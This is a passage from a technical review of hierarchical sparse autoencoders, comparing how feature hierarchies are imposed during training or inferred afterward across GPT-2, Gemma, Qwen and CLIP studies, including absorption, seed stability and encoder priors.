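One novel latent in the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents fires on "make sure". The nearest directions in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 fell below the similarity threshold, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. A hierarchy linking these two dictionaries would leave more than two fifths of the larger one's latents without a parent, unless it accepted links below the threshold.

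Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts instead of joining them. Leask and colleagues linked each small-dictionary latent to every large-dictionary latent whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold. Latents connected directly or through others form a group, and the method swaps the whole group at once. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Their effect on the error is less clear, since Leask and colleagues report an average improvement in the main results but write in an appendix that swaps generally raised it. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

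They also compared SAEs of the same size, and 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Only about 6% look novel when the size stays the same, so most of the novelty in the larger dictionary must come from its size. But this comparison also shows that a link above the threshold can connect two latents at the same level of the hierarchy. For example, one latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents had a similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the SAE with 768, and the two fired strongly on the same inputs. A rule that always takes parents from the smaller dictionary would make one the parent of the other, even though they represent essentially the same feature.

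### Splitting or composition

If one small-dictionary latent links to several large-dictionary latents, the group looks like feature splitting and fits a tree. But some large-dictionary latents closely resemble several small-dictionary latents at once. These look like compounds, such as "blue square", and they break the tree because they have more than one parent. Keeping only each such latent's strongest link would restore the tree but hide the composition.

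A similarity threshold can also hide the fact that a feature is a compound. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, an equal mixture has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough for both links in GPT-2. With twice as much "square" as "blue", the similarities are 0.89 and 0.45. Only the link to "square" remains, so the compound looks like an ordinary case of splitting. An equal mixture of three features has a similarity of 0.58 with each and counts as novel, although it combines only features that the smaller dictionary already has. At the Gemma threshold of 0.4, even an equal mixture of six features keeps all six links.

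Subtracting the parent should reveal a compound, but this can also fail because small dictionaries are incomplete, as the novel latents show. If the smaller dictionary has no "blue" latent, subtracting "square" from "blue square" leaves a remainder that matches no latent, so "blue square" is mistaken for a kind of square in the sense that a corgi is a kind of dog.

### SAEs trained on decoder directions

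A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE to find compound latents within that one dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. About four meta-latents were active on each direction, and the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E".

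"Scientist" and "famous person" would be reasonable parents for an Einstein latent, since Einstein was both. But electricity is only a topic associated with him, and the capital "E" is only part of how his name is spelled. A meta-SAE therefore gives a latent several candidate parents without distinguishing the categories that include it from mere associations.

To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would get 20%. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

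The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. This supports their view that large-dictionary latents are composed of small-dictionary ones. However, the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. In the Einstein latent, part of this remainder may distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. The latent would then be a special case with several parents, rather than just a combination of them.

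How well latents decompose depends on how the SAE was trained. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on flat BatchTopK dictionaries and on Matryoshka ones, with a quarter as many meta-latents as latents. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the flat dictionaries' decoder directions but 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Part of the overlap among a flat dictionary's directions therefore comes from its training and not from the network, and absorption is a likely cause. The overlap can still help a researcher find a lost parent feature.

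Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to remove the overlap by running a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE during training and penalizing latents whose directions the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. In GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firings of two latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty increased both the correlation and the error, the latter by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even when their overlap reflects a real relation in the data. If so, removing all overlap would remove evidence of real parents along with the compounds.

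### Cascaded SAEs

In *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to build a hierarchy. They train a lower SAE with 20,000 latents on the activations of a model that handles both images and text, and an upper SAE with 10,000 latents on the lower one's decoder directions. Each lower latent gets a single parent, the upper latent that responds most strongly to its direction. In one example, "truck" and "jeep" come under "vehicle". The single-parent rule produces a tree even when a lower latent is a compound of several concepts, so "Einstein" would go under either "scientist" or "famous people", but not both.

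The two SAEs train together, so the upper one can reshape the lower one's directions to make them easier to group. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters on ImageNet photographs with the model Qwen3-VL. They scored each group by how similar its members' typical images were, with a maximum score of 1.

| How the groups arose | Mean similarity within groups |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower SAE trained together | 0.778 |
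| Agglomerative clustering of the lower directions | 0.703 |
| Spectral clustering of the lower directions | 0.649 |
| Upper SAE unable to influence the lower one | 0.633 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the upper SAE is more effective than clustering after training. But it scored below both clustering methods when it couldn't influence the lower SAE. Its advantage seems to come from changing the lower SAE's latents, which makes the cascaded SAE a way to impose a hierarchy and weakens the case for using it to infer one.

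They also inferred hierarchies from flat SAEs of two sizes, linking each latent in a dictionary of 20,000 to the latent it fired with most often in a dictionary of 10,000. On the same model and photographs, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.64, depending on the type of SAE. The comparison is hard to interpret because the score measures only similarity. With joint training, the median group scored 0.9999, so the latents in a typical group responded to almost the same images on average. Near-duplicate latents would score higher than latents for "truck" and "jeep", although the near-duplicates would make a worse hierarchy.

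In a steering test, Zhao and colleagues raised the activations of all the lower latents in a group and checked whether the concept appeared in the model's captions. It did in 67.8% of cases, compared with 58.4% when they raised only the best single latent and 10.6% without steering. The group has a shared effect on the output, but the intervention acted only on the lower latents, so it doesn't show that the network has a separate parent variable.

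### Two descriptions of one activation vector

The same gap remains when a small-dictionary latent splits cleanly into two large-dictionary latents. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activation vectors, one coarsely and the other finely, and a link between their latents relates these two descriptions.

Suppose a network has directions for "corgi" and "poodle" with a similarity of 0.8, but no separate variable for "dog". In a small SAE with only one latent for both breeds, that latent's direction would probably lie midway between the two, with a similarity of 0.95 to each. A larger SAE would have a latent for each breed. Comparing the two dictionaries would then give a "dog" parent with two children, although the network has only the two breed directions. Even if the breed directions were at right angles, the midway direction would have a similarity of 0.71 to each and pass the GPT-2 threshold.

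The coarse description may still be accurate and useful, since the network could treat corgis and poodles alike because their directions overlap.

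## The view that both hierarchies reflect the method

Some researchers doubt that either an imposed or an inferred hierarchy reveals the network's own organization, because both depend on priors, which are assumptions built into a method before it processes any data. When a coarse and a fine description both fit the same activations, the sparsity rule determines which one a flat SAE learns. A hierarchy inferred from that SAE's dictionary inherits this prior, and imposing a hierarchy during training adds another.

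A dictionary with three latents, "animal", "dog" and "comma", has eight possible patterns of activity. A TopK rule with $k = 2$ rules out only the one in which all three fire. A gate that lets "dog" fire only when "animal" does rules out two more, "dog" alone and "dog" with "comma". The flat rule is looser, but it also affects what the SAE learns. On a token that involves all three concepts, the SAE has to drop one or merge two, for example by absorbing "animal" into "dog".

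### Encoders and the shapes of concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, extend this argument to SAE encoders in general. An encoder first computes one number per latent, $v = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$. In the common designs, the next step amounts to replacing $v$ with the nearest point in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted codes, or to a combination of such steps:

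$$f(x) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2.$$

For a ReLU encoder, which sets negative numbers to zero, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every vector without negative entries. For a TopK encoder, $\mathcal{S}$ contains only those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. If $v = (3, 1, -2)$, ReLU returns $(3, 1, 0)$ and TopK with $k = 1$ returns $(3, 0, 0)$.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, as does a JumpReLU latent, which has its own threshold. A TopK latent fires only if it outranks other latents, so its region depends mainly on the direction of the input. A latent can match a concept exactly only if the encoder allows a region with the same shape as the one the concept's inputs fill. Hindupur and colleagues call this a duality because an encoder implies an assumption about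 how the network arranges concepts, and a known arrangement implies a suitable encoder. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hierarchies may well violate both assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the concepts that a flat boundary may fail to separate. The concept "animal" probably varies in more ways than the concept "corgi", in which case no single $k$ suits both.

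To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents had moderate scores on both. A new encoder called SpaDE, which measures the distance from the input to a set of stored points, scored 1 on both.

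The same experiment shows how an encoder can create a false hierarchy. Hindupur and colleagues grouped the points by the similarity of their codes. With ReLU and JumpReLU codes, three separate clusters ended up in one group. With SpaDE codes, one cluster split in two. Someone looking for a hierarchy could take the first result for a parent with three children and the second for a parent with two, although the researchers hadn't built a hierarchy into the data.

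In another experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK brought the error on a cluster below 20% of its variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions, while the other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster.

These results show that encoders differ in what they can find, but not that they find only structure that matches their built-in assumptions. SpaDE had an advantage because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they tested. The concepts in their experiments are also mutually exclusive, whereas in a hierarchy a child feature always occurs with its parent, so the experiments don't measure how well any encoder handles a hierarchy.

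### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. If the SAE recovered features that the network already had, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the share fell to 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

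Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They suggest dividing the space into useful categories and then subdividing those, which makes the hierarchy partly the researcher's choice.

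A parent–child link can reappear across seeds only if both of its latents do. If each had an independent 42% chance, both would reappear 18% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because parents fire often, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that recur across seeds fire more than twice as often as those that don't.

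Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other SAEs contained a match. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared types of SAE at similar sparsity, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary at several nested sparsity levels.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
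|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

Nesting the sparsity levels made the latents more reproducible across seeds. The added structure may help training find real features, as an advocate of imposing a hierarchy could argue, but a stronger prior also reduces the seed's influence on the result. Reproducibility alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a method that ignored the network and always returned the same dictionary would have 100% stable latents.

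Agreement between seeds also depends heavily on settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a small model with three seeds. About 64% of latents had a match in both other seeds at $k = 64$, but only 3.4% did at $k = 256$, where most latents rarely fired.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that good training choices can make dictionaries consistent. Their TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents, which is a different measure from the share of latents above 0.7. They also cite a theorem under which a sparse dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem requires that reconstruction is perfect, that no two sparse codes produce the same vector, and that the data include sufficiently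 varied codes.

Hierarchical data can fail the last requirement. In the earlier absorption example, the child never occurs without the parent, so the faithful dictionary and the absorbing one both reconstruct every token perfectly with at most two active latents. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose between them. Training might produce the absorbing dictionary with every seed, in which case the results would be perfectly consistent across seeds but still lack the parent.

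Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the instability to the encoder, which computes a code in a single pass. Replacing it with a search for the best code for each input raised agreement between dictionaries on real activations by 17.6% over the average of six types of SAE. In synthetic tests, agreement across seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. Agreement is therefore useful evidence of recovery, but the synthetic concepts occurred independently, so there were no parent features for child features to absorb.

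Gerasimov and colleagues found that even unstable latents lie in a region of activation space that is much the same from seed to seed, although their individual directions vary. They reproduced the effect by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. Unstable latents in such a region therefore aren't pure noise, because the network determines the plane and only the way the SAE divides it depends on the seed.

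### Curves cut into siblings

An SAE has the same freedom with curved concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colors along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation along one of these curves, such as from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curve affects what the network does.

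An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the space the curve occupies, or it could divide the curve into pieces and give each piece its own latent. Five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, fell between these two, with many partly redundant latents that each covered a stretch of the curve. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the final digit and fired once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A tree might therefore put "1987" under "the 1980s" or under "years ending in 7", although the network represents it as a point on a curve.

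Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can produce a hierarchy from a curve that has no levels. Suppose a network represents hue as a circle. A small dictionary covers the circle with six latents, 60° apart. A larger one has twelve, 30° apart, with one 15° to either side of each of the six. Linking each latent in the larger dictionary to the most similar one in the smaller, at a cosine similarity of 0.97, gives six parents with two children each.

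Now suppose another seed puts the six latents 30° further around the circle. Each has a similarity of 0.87 to a latent from the first run, so all six count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7. But every child now has a different sibling, so matching latents are not enough to show that the trees match.

Latents for different pieces of a curve can also pass tests meant for real siblings. Siblings in the Tree SAEs of Cao and colleagues seldom fire together, but latents for separate stretches of a curve would also seldom fire together.

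Curves probably don't explain most of the instability, though. Latents that divide up a curve finely have close neighbors, so if arbitrary cuts caused most of the instability, latents with close neighbors should be the least stable. Lim and colleagues expected this but found that these latents recurred more often. Matched latents also fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

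Some of the lost structure can also be recovered after training. In a small test with three latents each for colors, days and temperatures, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that statistics on which latents fire together separated the three concepts well, while the similarity of decoder directions did not. One of these statistics also counts latents as related when they tend not to fire together, so it can connect distant pieces of one curve. This favors inferring structure afterward, but the result is a group of latents with no parent among them.

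### Features of the data

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, raises a problem that would remain even if every seed and encoder gave the same result. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe patterns in a layer's activity, from "features of the model", which the network uses in its computations.

In one of its examples, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve. The activations therefore follow the curve too, and an SAE can learn it, although no computation in the network depends on it. In another example, an SAE divides a curve into 500 segments, while later layers use 100 directions, spaced more closely where precision matters. A researcher can't tell that the two divisions differ without looking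 at the later layers.

The relation between "dog" and "animal" could likewise be present in the activations without any later layer using it. Imposing a hierarchy during training doesn't rule this out, because those designs still learn from a single layer's activations. Bushnaq goes further in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, arguing that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

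Readers of the post raised two main objections. The first was that a researcher can alter a feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected, which would help separate features of the model from those of the data. The second was that a description in human concepts is useful even if the network divides things differently. On this view, if an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle" but none for "red", their effects on later layers still cover everything that "red" does. The reply was that individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and that the whole task is to find which combinations the network uses. A defender of the post conceded that its argument is not conclusive.

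### Comparing priors

Every method has a prior, but some priors fit a given network better than others, and researchers can test the fit when they already know part of the answer. In the first-letter test, where the labels came from spelling, absorption was far more common in the flat dictionary than in the Matryoshka one, so the flat prior did worse on those parent features. The linear probe used in the test also has a prior, that a single direction carries each letter, but it doesn't assume sparsity, which is the assumption in dispute.

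A hierarchy is also better supported if it appears under different priors. If "dog" comes under "animal" with ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka training, none of these methods can be the sole reason. But all three describe an activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions, and all three split curves into pieces. A hierarchy they agree on could still be an artifact of that shared assumption.

Several checks would separate the three positions, because each position predicts a different result.

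| Check | Flat training loses real parents | Flat training keeps real parents | The method produces both trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label parents without using the SAE | Labels confirm imposed parents that the flat dictionary lacks | Labels confirm the inferred parents | Labels confirm few parents of either kind |
| Change the seed or the encoder | Imposed links mostly stay | Inferred links mostly stay | Links change, even where latents match |
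| Remove the hierarchy from the data | Imposed links lose their fit | Most inferred links disappear | Both trees look much as before |
| Alter the parent inside the network | Imposed parents affect their children's cases | Inferred parents do so too | Parents have no shared effect of their own |

The seed studies above match individual latents, but the seed check has to compare the links between parents and children. A researcher could take the linked pairs in which both latents have a counterpart in another run and count how many of those pairs of counterparts are also parent and child. Similar directions are also weak evidence that two latents are counterparts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched latents have the same effect on the output when removed.

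Removing the hierarchy from the data does not change the number of links in an imposed design such as the Luo HSAE, which fixes that number in advance. The comparison therefore has to use something that training can change, such as activation coverage.

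## Direct comparisons of imposed and inferred hierarchies

Three studies have compared both kinds of hierarchy on the same activations. Luo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each tested their own design and reported that the imposed hierarchy was better. Grandien and colleagues tested other people's designs and found that a flat dictionary gave a more sensible hierarchy than the Muchane H-SAE. The studies used different scores, several of which favor one approach by construction.

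### The Luo HSAE against links drawn afterward

To infer a hierarchy, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes as those in the Luo HSAE, on the same activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. After training, they linked the latents once by similarity of encoder direction. The Luo HSAE applies the same rule repeatedly during training.

Three of their four measures depend only on when latents fire. The first is activation coverage, and the second is its reverse, the share of a parent's active inputs on which a given child is also active. The third is a Hamming distance, which counts the parents that fire without any of their children or stay inactive when at least one child fires. Suppose "dog" and "oak" fire on a token, so their parents "animal" and "plant" should fire. If the parents that fire are "animal" and "tool", the distance is 2, because "plant" should have fired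 and "tool" should not have.

| Network and layer | Coverage, imposed / inferred | Child given parent, imposed / inferred | Hamming distance, imposed / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.33 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

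The imposed hierarchy did better in every row, and also at higher values of L0. But at layer 13 the inferred links had 86% of the coverage of the imposed ones, even though they came from a dictionary that was not trained to form a hierarchy. Random links would have almost no coverage, because only about 50 of at least 2,048 latents are active on each token, so an average parent fires on at most 2.4% of tokens.

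Coverage depended more on the network than on the method. In Qwen3-4B, the average parent in both hierarchies did not fire about two thirds of the times its child did. These averages weight rare and common pairs equally. The Hamming distance for Qwen3-4B is not nearly as bad as its coverage, which suggests that common pairs agree better than rare ones.

The gap between the two hierarchies is hard to interpret because the Luo HSAE trains parents and children to agree, and greater agreement scores better on all three measures. Without the parent–children term in its loss, its Hamming distance at layer 13 was 29.7, still below the inferred hierarchy's 36.1, but that version keeps random substitution, which also trains for agreement. Luo and colleagues note that without either mechanism, the design would reduce to independent SAEs, so the whole advantage comes from training for agreement.

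A hierarchy would also get perfect scores if each parent had a single child that fired on exactly the same tokens. Both probabilities would be 1 and the Hamming distance would be 0. Broad parents score worse, because if a parent has ten children that never fire together, the probability of a child given the parent can't average more than 0.1, however good the hierarchy is. The Hamming distance also counts an error whenever "animal" fires without a particular kind of animal, as it should in "the animals fled". So the rise from 0.34 to 0.43 at layer 13 could mean that children became more relevant to their parents or just that they became closer copies of them.

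The fourth measure is less closely tied to the loss. Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 linked pairs of latents and gave the language model Qwen3-Max 15 passages for each latent, marking the tokens on which that latent fired. The model then classified each pair by whether one latent's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. Pairs from the imposed hierarchy passed this test more often. This is better evidence than the firing scores, since unrelated latents that happen to fire together should fail, and so should duplicates if the model follows the instructions strictly.

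However, the prompt didn't identify the supposed parent, so a reversed link could still pass. Luo and colleagues also compared only the two hierarchies and didn't test how often the model would accept random pairs. The 15 passages came mostly from each latent's strongest activations, so they would rarely show a parent inactive where its child was active.

Inference could also have produced a better hierarchy than the one in this study. The study linked latents by encoder direction, but three of the four tests concerned firing patterns. Linking latents by how often they fire together would very likely have raised the inferred hierarchy's coverage. An inferred hierarchy can also leave out doubtful links, which benefits the Luo HSAE itself. When Luo and colleagues gave every latent a parent instead of leaving out the worst-fitting 20%, the Hamming distance worsened from 21.3 to 24.0.

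### The Tree SAE's own links against masked cosine similarity

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with flat TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. All had 24,576 latents, except in a separate test of other sizes. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the half of the dictionary that fires more often, since frequent latents are more likely to have children. They identified each parent's children using the binary form of masked cosine similarity. For Tree SAEs, they also identified children from the built-in links, and for each parent they took as many children by similarity as it had in the tree.

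The score was the share of parent-child pairs that passed the reconstruction test. The test is strict because a random latent has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs scored substantially higher than the other types, whichever way the researchers found the children. Within a Tree SAE, the built-in links scored only slightly higher than masked cosine similarity. The ranking was the same with 6,144 and 49,152 latents.

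Of the comparisons in the three studies, only the one within a Tree SAE holds the dictionary fixed and changes just the links. It seems to show that imposing a hierarchy mainly improves the latents, after which inference finds the links almost as well. But the gate also makes those links easier to infer, because it gives every built-in child full coverage. Binary similarity ranks pairs by coverage, so all the built-in children tie for first place. Masked cosine similarity can go wrong only by choosing other latents that also have full coverage. Its success may therefore be mostly due to the gate, which a flat dictionary doesn't have.

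Cao and colleagues judged the SAEs by their own condition, which also favors the Tree SAE because they chose its loss to satisfy that condition. Matryoshka SAEs are a partial control, since they use the same cumulative loss and the researchers matched the number of active latents in each part of the dictionary. Tree SAEs still scored higher, so the loss alone doesn't explain their lead.

The gate may explain some of this result, because a Tree SAE turns off the child wherever the parent is inactive. The parent is therefore active on every token that the child's probe learns to pick out, which makes the parent's direction a useful cue for the probe even if the two concepts have little in common. Two latents could score higher as a pair for this reason alone. The effect has limits, because the false parent "time" still scored low for party names, where it fired only faintly.

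This test uses no judge or outside labels. It shows that Tree SAEs satisfy the reconstruction condition more often, which is a real property of the dictionaries. Whether this makes their hierarchies more faithful to GPT-2 depends on whether the condition is a good definition of a parent feature.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues first drew on older work on taxonomies to define what a good hierarchy requires, then chose their scores. None of the scores needs human labels.

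| Requirement | Example | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | "Dog" responds to one recognizable thing | Similarity among the images on which the latent fires, weighted by how strongly it fires |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Dog" is more specific than "animal" | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | "Dog" and "cat" have something in common | Similarity between the siblings' typical images |
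| Activation implication | "Animal" fires whenever "dog" does | Activation coverage |
| Activation dominance | "Animal" fires at least as strongly as "dog" | Share of joint firings in which it does |
| Frequent refinement | When "animal" fires, some kind of animal usually fires too | Share of the parent's firings with at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | "Animal" fires more strongly when its children do | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's |

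They applied the scores to six types of SAE: a flat TopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with nested prefixes, Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka version with nested sparsity levels, an MP-SAE, the Muchane H-SAE, and the EWG-SAE, which puts latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. All had about 6,100 latents and were trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 representations of captioned web images. Each CLIP or DINOv2 vector represented a whole image, while each Gemma 4 vector represented one of 280 patches.

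The Muchane H-SAE comes with its own graph. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues inferred one from weighted coverage with a threshold of 0.9. The results for CLIP, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Type of SAE | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at the third level or deeper | Overlap between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 0.02 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 0.01 |
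| Matryoshka, nested prefixes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 0.32 |
| Muchane H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 0.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Overlap here means the number of images on which two siblings both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.

About a third of the flat dictionary's latents entered the graph, and they formed a sensible hierarchy by the scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled one another. The activations fit this hierarchy less well. When a parent fired on an image, its children seldom did, and the activation strengths of parent and child were largely inconsistent.

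In the Muchane H-SAE, parents and children fired together consistently, as the gate guarantees. But the abstractness score was close to 0, meaning that almost every child appeared more general than its parent. Random pairs would score 0.5.

This score rates a latent as general if its images have little in common, so it can't distinguish a latent for "animal" from one that fires on a jumble of unrelated images. Grandien and colleagues looked at examples and found the children mostly incoherent. One parent covered kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. The researchers describe the problem as poor child latents more than a bad hierarchy. Consistent with this, the typical images of two random latents had an average similarity of 0.85 in the Muchane H-SAE and 0.61 in the flat SAE. One would expect the higher similarity if many sublatents respond to mixed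 images that average out to much the same thing.

Nested sparsity gave by far the deepest graph, but its depth was partly repetition. Specificity increased most clearly between the first and second levels, and the levels below differed little. About 1,700 latents, roughly half the graph, overlapped a sibling by more than 0.5. Some of these could be near-copies of one concept stacked at different levels, in which case counting levels would overstate how rich the hierarchy is.

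Nested prefixes performed worse than their results on language models suggest. They improved the activation scores, but the latents were mostly abstract, and the abstractness score was near chance. The smallest prefix had only 96 latents for 768-dimensional vectors, so feature hedging may have blended many concepts in its latents. The EWG-SAE was no better than the flat SAE and often slightly worse.

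### Soft absorption

In the inferred graphs, few parents are inactive where their children are active, because the 0.9 threshold removes such pairs. A high activation implication score is therefore no more informative for these graphs than for a gated model, where the architecture forces parents to be active whenever their children are.

The threshold also affects which part of a flat dictionary the other scores describe. Zhang and colleagues examined latents that absorb a first-letter parent, such as a latent for "st" that fires on words where the latent for "s" does not. No absorbing latent fired only on inputs where its parent fired, and in 99.99% of cases neither latent's inputs contained all of the other's. The first result follows from the definition of absorption, since an absorbing latent must fire where its parent doesn't. But the results confirm that a graph built on coverage will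 tend to omit the pairs that absorption has damaged most, so the flat SAE's good scores come from the pairs that remain.

Even among those, Grandien and colleagues found a weaker form called soft absorption, in which the parent fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, if "dog" fires at 1, 2 and 3 on three images and "animal" fires at 5, 4 and 3, coverage is 100% and "animal" is always at least as strong as "dog", but their rank correlation is −1. The average correlation was positive for every type of SAE, but each type had many parents with a negative correlation. This includes the Muchane H-SAE, whose gate requires the parent to be active but not strong.

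Chanin and colleagues' toy model, in which absorption develops gradually, predicts this pattern, so soft absorption is a plausible result of the sparsity rule. The correlation score is better evidence for it than the dominance score, because a parent can be weaker than its child even without absorption. For example, if the network represents a dog as one part "animal" and two parts "dog", a perfectly faithful dictionary will fail the dominance test on every dog.

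### Why the studies disagree

Grandien and colleagues didn't test the Luo HSAE or the Tree SAE, so their results contradict only the claims made for the designs they did test, mainly the Muchane H-SAE. Muchane and colleagues concluded that their design learns hierarchical semantics, but supported this largely with selected examples, whereas Grandien and colleagues averaged over every link. Both could be right if the good families are a minority.

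The two versions of the design also differed greatly in size. Muchane and colleagues used about 16,000 top-level latents. To match the other SAEs, Grandien and colleagues used 361, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a CLIP vector. With 32 of them active at a time, an average top-level latent fired on 9% of images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in the original. A latent that fires that often is unlikely to represent one clear concept for its sublatents to refine. The poor result may be due more to the small size of this H-SAE than to the design in general.

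Modality may also matter. A vector for a whole image has to represent every object in the scene, while a token often concerns one thing, though it also carries context. Some results on Gemma 4 are closer to the language-model setting because they use image patches inside a model that also processes text. The main trends were the same there, but none of the tests in this study used text.

The number of links required from each method probably matters more. The Luo HSAE and the inferred hierarchy it was compared with both gave parents to 80% of the latents outside the smallest SAE, and the inferred links had an average coverage of 0.66. The flat graph for CLIP used a third of the dictionary and kept only links with a weighted coverage of at least 0.9. The first study therefore tested inference on most latents, while the second tested it only on a minority with high-coverage links. A fairer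 comparison would take the same number of top-ranked links from each method and score them with the same outside judge.

The MP-SAE's graph for CLIP was empty, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the design as suited to hierarchical concepts and supports this with synthetic tests. The method of building the graph could be the cause, and Grandien and colleagues suggest that the MP-SAE may need a different way of drawing links. But that wouldn't fully explain the result, because an encoder that worked on CLIP as intended would pick "animal" and then "dog" on the same image, and coverage would be high.

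### What stayed the same across networks

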